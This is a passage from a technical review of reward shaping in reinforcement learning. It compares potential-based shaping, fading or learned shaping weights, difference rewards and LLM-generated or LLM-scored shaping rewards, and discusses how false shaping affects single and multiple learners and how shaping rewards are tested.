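For example, suppose the agent already has correct values of 5 for the right action and 4 for the wrong one, and the advice adds 3 to the wrong one. The agent picks the wrong action while 3ξ is greater than 1. With C = 50, this lasts 34 episodes.

Once ξ is zero, the agent is an ordinary SARSA learner, so under the usual conditions it finds the best policy no matter how bad the advice was.

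On the same four-square grid, the agent found the best policy despite the bad advice. It also learned faster with good advice, though only slightly, because the task was so easy. Of the four values of C tested, 5 worked best with bad advice and 50 with good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good therefore can't choose the best value in advance. A wrong choice did little harm in this small task, where an agent with bad advice and C = 50 recovered soon after the advice ended. The larger tests, on a 20 × 20 grid and on balancing a pole, used only good advice.

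### A horizon that grows

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the designer's scores as a temporary substitute for the distant future. The agent receives

r + (1 − λ)γh(s')

and discounts later rewards by λγ instead of γ. Here h(s') is the designer's guess at the value of the next state, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything after that. At λ = 1, the guess disappears and the agent faces the original task. Training begins with a lower λ, which makes the problem easier, and raises it over time.

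The price is that a false guess can change the best policy, which a potential cannot do. With the backwards scores on the three-state path (20 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C) and γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| λ | Stay in A for ever | Go directly to C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 16.4 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 6.2 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |

Staying in A is the agent's best choice until λ exceeds about 0.91. With potential-based shaping, the direct route was better by 9 from the start, despite the same false scores.

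Cheng and colleagues proved a limit on this damage. If the guess differs from the true values by at most ε, apart from a constant added to every state, then the loss from solving the altered task is at most

ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, this is about 30ε at λ = 0.5 and 3.6ε at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1, the loss from the guess is zero. In the paper's example, a row of ten cells, a bad guess prevented the agent from finding the best policy at λ = 0.5, but not as λ approached 1.

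A good guess can come from a poor policy. In the same example, the values of an agent that moved at random gave better guidance than those of a short-sighted agent that earned more from the starting cell. The random agent's values rose and fell along the row in the same way as the true values.

The designer sets how fast λ rises. In the experiments it followed a curve that climbs quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, but the best settings for a simulated hopping robot kept λ almost constant at 0.95. Performance dropped when λ was above 0.98. The guess in that task came from earlier training data and was useful enough to keep, so the test provides little evidence about how quickly the method discards a false guess. None of the robot experiments used a deliberately false guess.

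### Weights learned from the task reward

A timetable takes no account of whether the shaping is helping. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, instead let the program learn how much of the shaping to use. The agent trains on

r + z(s,a) f(s,a)

where f is the designer's shaping reward and z is a weight that can differ between states and actions. A second level of learning adjusts z to increase the task reward r that the resulting policy earns.

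Suppose an agent chooses equally often between moving left, which earns 0, and moving right, which earns 1. The designer wrongly adds 1 for moving left. With a weight of 1, both moves earn 1, so the agent has no reason to change. If the program lowers the weight slightly, the agent's next update favours moving right and the task reward rises, so the program lowers the weight further. Once the weight falls below zero, the bonus becomes a penalty for moving left and helps the agent learn to move right.

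The difficult part is working out how changing the weights will affect the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first gives the policy the weights as an input, so that it can respond to them directly. The second calculates how the latest policy update would have differed with other weights. The third also includes the effect of earlier updates.

They tested the methods on balancing a pole for up to 200 steps, over 20 runs. The agent lost 1 when the pole fell and received no other task reward. In the harmful version, it also lost 0.1 whenever it pushed the pole back towards upright. Agents that used this shaping in full did badly throughout. When agents could choose a push of any strength, those using the first approximation balanced the pole for about 130 steps and those using the other two for about 180, close to PPO without shaping. The weights on the shaping reward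 had become negative, which turned the penalty for pushing the pole towards upright into a reward. Agents that started again with these weights learned faster and ended up better than PPO without shaping.

Random advice was harder to use because similar situations could carry opposite rewards. In the version with a fixed set of pushes, all three methods reduced the damage but did not remove it, reaching about 150 steps compared with 170 for PPO without shaping.

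Hu and colleagues also tested advice that was correct when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. With this advice, weights that could differ between states worked better than a single weight for the whole task. When the advice was entirely good or entirely bad, the learner with a single weight learned faster because it had less to learn.

This method sets no time at which the shaping stops influencing the learner, and useful shaping can gain influence. With good advice, the average weights rose from 1 to between 1.5 and 1.8 under two of the approximations. Hu and colleagues derived how the task reward changes with the weights, but did not prove that the final policy is optimal. Weights that vary between states would also break the cancellation in potential-based shaping, much as a weight that changes over time does. The program also cannot evaluate the advice unless the task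 reward varies between attempts.

### Measured performance and exact guarantees

In the August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma found no method that adds a shaping reward, chooses it by measured performance and also preserves the best policies exactly. Of the six performance-driven methods reviewed, five had no formal guarantee and one had a weaker guarantee. Bahrpeyma calls this "an observation about the reviewed literature, not a theorem". A program that searches for whatever raises the return won't necessarily stay within the potential-based form, but a designer could restrict the search to potentials.

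For a single learner, such a search could only find a potential that speeds up learning, since the best return stays the same. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general condition for two-level shaping to be well defined: the shaped task must have only one optimal policy, or all its optimal policies must do equally well on the true task. Potential-based shaping always meets this condition for one agent.

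A game with several equilibria might not meet the corresponding condition, because the same potential can lead to a good equilibrium in one run and a poor one in the next. The 2026 paper suggests adding a rule that selects one solution. Independent learners follow no such rule, so a program would have to train them several times to find out which equilibrium a potential usually leads to.

*LLM-ALSO* (2026) uses measured performance to choose potential-based shaping for groups of cooperating agents. Language models propose settings for the potential, and the program adopts a proposal only if it does well in short trial runs. It then reconsiders the settings at a few points during training and measures performance on the task reward alone. This could catch a potential that slows learning. But a potential that leads quickly to a mediocre equilibrium, as the bad one did in Devlin and Kudenko's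 six-state game, may still do well in a short trial.

### Agents that have already settled

Suppose false shaping in a longer task has led two agents to (a1, b1) in the coordination game from the introduction, where each receives 5 instead of 10. The designer then removes the shaping completely. Neither agent has a reason to switch alone, even if both still explore. If each picks a random action in 10% of rounds, the second agent plays b0 in 5% of rounds, so the first earns 0.5 on average from a0 and 4.75 from a1. a0 becomes the better choice for the first agent only if the second picks at random more than two thirds of the time.

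The shaping therefore has to lose its influence before the agents settle. In the six-state game, agents with the bad potential settled after about 10,000 episodes. Withdrawing the potential over the first 50 episodes might have left them time to recover, but withdrawing it over 20,000 episodes would probably have been too slow.

Judging shaping by its measured effect could even make the problem worse. Suppose one of the agents at (a1, b1) receives correct advice to play a0. If it follows the advice while the other agent continues as before, its average reward falls from 4.75 to 0.5. A program that adjusts each agent's weights separately would learn to ignore the advice or reverse it. The program would find that the advice is good only if it tried it on both agents at once.

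Fading beliefs have a different problem, because the reward for a0 depends on what the other agent does. The reward's distribution changes as that agent learns, so Marom and Rosman's proof no longer applies. The belief also gives old observations as much weight as new ones. If an agent starts with an expected reward of 0 and m = 100, then receives 0 from a0 in 900 rounds and 10 in the next 100, its belief rises only to about 0.9. A false belief about a state also stops fading if the agents stop visiting that state.

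Withdrawing advice should work better when the advice is holding agents in a position that is not an equilibrium. Mannion's shepherds who crowded into the middle pasture, for example, would probably have spread out once the advice was gone. But for the same reason, the shepherds who followed good advice against their own interests would probably have lost much of their excellent total without it.

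No published experiment appears to have given several learners false shaping, discounted it by one of these four methods, and measured which equilibrium the learners reached. The original tests used single agents, except for one in backgammon, a two-player zero-sum game. In such games a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so that test could not show whether fading beliefs help agents avoid a poor one.

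*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) studies a group of agents that must cover landmarks without colliding. Each agent learns its own extra reward, which is added to a hand-written shaping reward. The hand-written reward is the same for every method and keeps its full weight throughout, so the agents cannot discount it if it is wrong.

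## How should shaping rewards for several learners be designed?

A group of learners may not recover from a false potential, so the designer has to find any faults in it before relying on it. The evidence favours using the team's own reward where possible, keeping the potential-based form if the equilibria must stay the same, and judging the result by the task reward over many separate runs.

### Difference rewards

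A difference reward compares the group's result with what it would have been without one agent's contribution. If G(z) is the team's result in situation z, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation with agent i removed, then agent i receives

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

The subtracted term is called the counterfactual. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, using a beach problem with five sections and 100 visitors that closely resembles Mannion's shepherd problem. A section with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/7), which is highest when x is 7.

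Suppose one section has 20 visitors and another has 4. Removing one visitor from the crowded section would raise that section's value from 1.15 to 1.26, so each visitor there gets a difference reward of −0.11. Removing one from the quiet section would lower its value from 2.26 to 1.95, so each visitor there gets about 0.3. If all 24 instead shared a team reward, they would learn little about their own choices.

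The designer needs to calculate the team's result with one agent missing, but doesn't need a theory about where visitors should go. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to estimate the reward for tasks where its formula is unknown. Errors in that network can mislead the agents, just as a false potential can.

### Two ways to combine them with potentials

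Devlin and colleagues proposed two combinations. The first, Counterfactual as Potential (CaP), keeps the team reward and uses the counterfactual as each agent's potential:

G + γΦᵢ(s') − Φᵢ(s), with Φᵢ(s) = G(s₋ᵢ)

CaP's potential is high when the other agents are doing well. It changes over time because it depends on where they are, but the theorem for dynamic potentials still applies, so CaP leaves the equilibria of the original game unchanged.

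The second combination, called DRiP, gives each agent its difference reward and adds shaping from a potential that the designer writes:

Dᵢ + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may not be those of the original game. The two sets are the same in a one-step game, because agent i's action can't affect what the others would achieve without it. In a longer game, agent i's actions can affect this, so the sets may differ. Suppose agent 2 is about to collect two flags. If agent 1 does nothing, the team gets 2 and agent 1's difference reward is 0. If agent 1 instead locks agent 2 out and collects one flag itself, the team gets only 1, but agent 1's difference reward rises to 1 because agent 2 could no longer collect anything alone.

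In the 2014 beach experiments, DRiP did best. With a strong potential that sent most visitors to one section, its agents settled 23.8 times faster than agents using difference rewards alone. CaP did better than the plain team reward but worse than the team reward with the strong potential. When episodes lasted five steps instead of one, CaP outperformed both.

A deliberately bad potential, which attracted visitors to sections that were already slightly too full, lowered final performance with either kind of reward. However, agents with difference rewards and the bad potential ended up doing about as well as agents with the team reward and its best potential.

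Difference rewards were less useful in a second task, where four agents had to observe four points on a grid. On a 100 × 100 grid, agents rewarded only for their own observations did better than agents with difference rewards. Adding a crude potential that drew agents away from the centre to difference rewards improved their result by 196% and made DRiP the best method again. Combining CaP and DRiP usually did worse than difference rewards alone, which Devlin and colleagues attribute to adding the same information twice.

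They recommend CaP if the original equilibria must be preserved and DRiP otherwise. Bahrpeyma suggests combining potentials that change over time with difference rewards in future work, since potentials address the delay before a reward and difference rewards address each agent's contribution to it.

### Who receives the bonus

The effect of a bonus can depend on which agent gets it. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained two simulated cooks separated by a counter, so one had to pass ingredients to the other. The designers' bonuses, which were not potential-based, rewarded steps such as putting an ingredient in the pot. The average task return was 65.6 when the cooks shared each bonus equally, but 0.4 when only the cook who performed the step received it, although the team's total bonus for each step was the same. With individual bonuses,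 the cook supplying ingredients received no bonus for passing them and stopped doing so.

This applies to learners that keep separate rewards. If every agent learns from one team total, the division makes no difference.

A potential can cause a similar problem if it measures each agent's progress separately. In another of Urgun and Gungor's tasks, two agents had to stand next to the same food item to collect it. The hand-written shaping reward used each agent's distance to its nearest food. Suppose there are three items at these distances:

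| Food | Distance from agent 1 | Distance from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

The shaping reward sends agent 1 to A and agent 2 to B, where neither can collect the item alone. The farther agent's distance is 9 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C, so the pair should meet at C. Urgun and Gungor used the farther agent's distance to diagnose the shaping. A designer could also use the negative of this distance as a potential for both agents.

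Agents with the nearest-food shaping learned faster, and their average return over the course of training was almost twice that of agents without shaping. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final return was 0.664 with shaping and 0.704 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Agents reached 0.882 with a revised reward that gave more credit for approaching a common target, but that reward was not guaranteed to preserve the equilibria.

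Assigning tasks in advance can avoid this conflict. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each agent's potential rises when the agent completes its own task. The researchers found this shaping crucial for learning the best policies.

### Adding a constant to the potential

A designer can also change how much agents explore without changing which non-terminal states have higher potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. This adds b to the shaping reward for every move between these states and keeps the differences between their potentials the same.

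The right constant depends on the initial estimates. If they all equal Q0, the first update raises an action's estimate when the total reward is above (1 − γ)Q0 and lowers it when the total reward is below that. Suppose Q0 is 0, γ is 0.95, every step gives a reward of −1, and two neighbouring states have potentials of 0.5 and 0.6. Choosing b = 1 adds −20 to both potentials, which is the discounted total of receiving −1 at every step forever.

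| Total reward | From 0.5 to 0.6 | From 0.6 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original potential | −0.93 | −1.125 |
| After adding −20 | 0.07 | −0.125 |

With the original potential, both moves look worse than actions the agent hasn't tried, so it tries those actions before repeating a good move. After the shift, it repeats the good move immediately. This saves time if the potential is right, but it should also make the agent follow a false potential more closely.

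The drawback is that the last step of an episode can earn a bonus even if the agent has not reached the goal. Terminal states must keep a potential of zero, so stepping into one from a state with a potential of −19.5 earns a bonus of 19.5. In the paper's grid test with a penalty per step, the agent in some runs kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. In runs with the recommended constant, the agent either learned very quickly or did not learn within 250,000 steps.

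The sign of b also matters. In a pole-balancing task with a reward of 1 per step, shaping helped when b was zero or negative, but a positive b left the agent's performance close to zero, probably because dropping the pole brought a large immediate bonus.

These tests used single agents. In a group, a constant added to the potential could also influence which equilibrium the agents find, because it changes how long they keep trying alternatives. In Devlin and Kudenko's flag maze, initial estimates of 600 sometimes led agents with conflicting plans to divide the flags. Adding 600 to the potential of every non-terminal state should have the same effect for a learner that stores its estimates in a table.

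### Potentials scored by AI models

AI models can now supply the judgements used to build a potential, and their mistakes become part of the shaping rewards. Müller and Kudenko used vision language models to compare images in seven robot-arm tasks. The models were right 47.7% to 75.3% of the time across the tasks, while always choosing the image in the same position would have been right 49.5% of the time. On four of the tasks, the model preferred the second image at least 80% of the time.

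The potential-based form limited the harm from inaccurate scores. On the five tasks where the model's accuracy was better than chance, its potential sped up learning, but adding the learned scores directly to the reward interfered with learning on three of them. On the other two tasks, where accuracy was close to chance, the potential still helped slightly.

Müller and Kudenko tested the effect of wrong judgements by replacing the model with correct answers and reversing a chosen share of them. They trained a robot to open a door, with 20 runs at each level of accuracy. Learning became more efficient once at least 60% of the answers were right. When most answers were wrong, the robot initially did worse than without shaping. Even when every answer was wrong, it learned the task and eventually did better than the unshaped robot. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misleading shaping may have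 made it explore more.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system using feedback from a language model should put that feedback into a potential or explicitly justify doing otherwise. The robot results support this advice for a single learner, but they don't show how wrong judgements from the model would affect a group of learners.

Other researchers use AI judgements to divide credit among agents. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) trains a separate potential-based reward for each agent from a language model's rankings. *MARS-RA* shows a model the camera images of two agents and asks which one contributes more to the team. It presents each pair in both orders, fits scores to the answers and converts the scores into potentials that sum to 1.

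With two agents, one win and one tie for agent 1 give it a potential of 0.75 and agent 2 a potential of 0.25. If the next comparison is a draw, both potentials become 0.5. With γ = 0.99, agent 1 then receives a shaping reward of −0.255 and agent 2 receives 0.245. Agent 1 can be penalized even if it did nothing wrong, because this potential measures an agent's relative contribution rather than the team's progress.

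*MARS-RA* reports final success rates of 46% to 68% on three robot tasks with two to four agents, and its method also beat the alternatives in a game with ten agents. More accurate judges and more comparisons both improved the results. But the proof behind the scores shows only that repeated comparisons converge on the judge's own stable preference, so more comparisons can remove random errors but can't correct a judge that consistently credits the wrong agent.

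### Rewards written as code

Language models can also write the whole shaping reward as code, usually without the potential-based form. Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults in such code: repeated bonuses, like the one that kept an agent walking in circles, and misunderstandings of the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stood for actions. The misunderstandings disappeared in their tests when the prompt fully described the actions and available data.

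A designer should test several generated rewards, because on a task with a key and a locked door, nearly all the variation in success came from differences between reward programs rather than between training runs with the same program. Wang and colleagues found that generating four candidates and choosing the best was competitive with repeated diagnosis and repair. When the first attempt and the repair process had the same detailed instructions, repair showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models.

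More specific diagnosis of the reward may still help with cooperation. Urgun and Gungor replayed recorded moments from the kitchen and compared the reward for acting with the reward for standing still. Picking up a worthless soup earned 5 more than standing still. Agents trained on this reward delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all of them invalid.

A language-model agent that received these measurements wrote a reward with an average return of 87.2, compared with 37.3 for the same agent without them. In a second kitchen, the returns were closer, at 380.4 with the measurements and 372.1 without. The researchers ran each search once per condition and trained learners on each selected reward five times, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

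*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier shaping theory does not cover the outdated rewards left in a replay buffer when a language model changes the shaping during training.

### Progress rewards for language-model agents

Researchers who train language models for long tasks often use the idea of a potential but give up its exact guarantee. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) rewarded a web-browsing agent for reaching intermediate milestones. Its success rate on a set of web tasks rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. They chose a looser form of shaping because, they explain, exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in such large environments. They also say their milestones do not bias the agent against its main goal, but the potential-based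 theorem can't support that claim for the looser form.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, rewarded individual proof steps that the Lean proof checker accepted. They interpret this as approximating a potential equal to the probability that the model can complete the proof from its current point. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's success rate rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on one set of problems and was almost unchanged on another (19.0% compared with 19.1%).

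The method credits each step with only its own reward, because adding later rewards made training unstable. A potential-based bonus is harmless only if the learner also counts the later shaping rewards that cancel it, so the exact guarantee doesn't apply here.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) concerns a program that learns to control the software around a language model. The paper proves that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged when the task has a fixed number of steps and the final potential is zero. But its experiments set every potential to zero, so they provide no evidence about how well shaping works.

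Each of these three studies trains a single agent. There may be no published experiment yet that uses potential-based progress rewards to train several language-model agents together. The single-agent gains are therefore weak evidence of which joint behaviour such a group would settle on.

### Testing a shaping reward

Every comparison should include agents trained on the task reward alone. In Urgun and Gungor's food task, shaping looked useful while the agents were learning but had no benefit at the end. Without the unshaped runs, a designer could easily have credited shaping with the final result. *LLM-ALSO* makes a similar comparison during training by testing each proposed change to the potential against a copy of the agents that continues without the change.

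Researchers should also report what share of runs reaches each equilibrium, or each distinct outcome if they can't identify the equilibria. In Devlin and Kudenko's six-state game, the false potential kept every pair from the best equilibrium but probably lowered the average reward only slightly. An average can also be a value that no run produced. After longer training, one of Urgun and Gungor's kitchen rewards had an average return of 101.9, but two of its five runs earned almost nothing, so the other three must have averaged about 170.

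Five runs are too few to measure such shares well. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is about 20 percentage points with five runs and 8 with thirty.

Testing agents with a deliberately wrong potential shows how much they depend on good advice, as the crowded-beach and reversed-label tests did. For several learners, the wrong potential should favour a mediocre equilibrium, since this kind did harm every time in Devlin's 2013 experiments. The test is worth repeating with longer episodes or more agents, since lengthening the beach task from one step to five reversed the ranking of two methods.

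The final score should use only the task's own reward, because bonuses that aren't potential-based can hide complete failure, as they did with the invalid soups. Urgun and Gungor selected their rewards by task return alone, then trained new agents with different random seeds to check the choice.

### Faults in the task reward

None of these tests can reveal a fault in the task reward if that reward is also the measure of success. Potential-based shaping preserves the task reward's ranking of policies, including any mistakes in it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that the incentive to finish in the right state has to come from the original reward, because a potential can't create it.

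In Wang, Gooding and colleagues' web tasks, for example, an automatic judge decides whether the agent has succeeded. If the judge accepted an order for the wrong product, a potential-based version of the milestones would preserve that mistake and could help the agent learn it sooner.

With several learners, the problem may be how the task reward is assigned to each agent. The shared reward in the flag maze gave an agent that went straight to the exit as much as the one that collected every flag. A better potential might encourage both agents to help, but if going straight to the exit was part of an equilibrium before shaping, it would still be part of one afterwards. A designer who wants to rule that behaviour out has to change the task reward and then check the equilibria of the new game.
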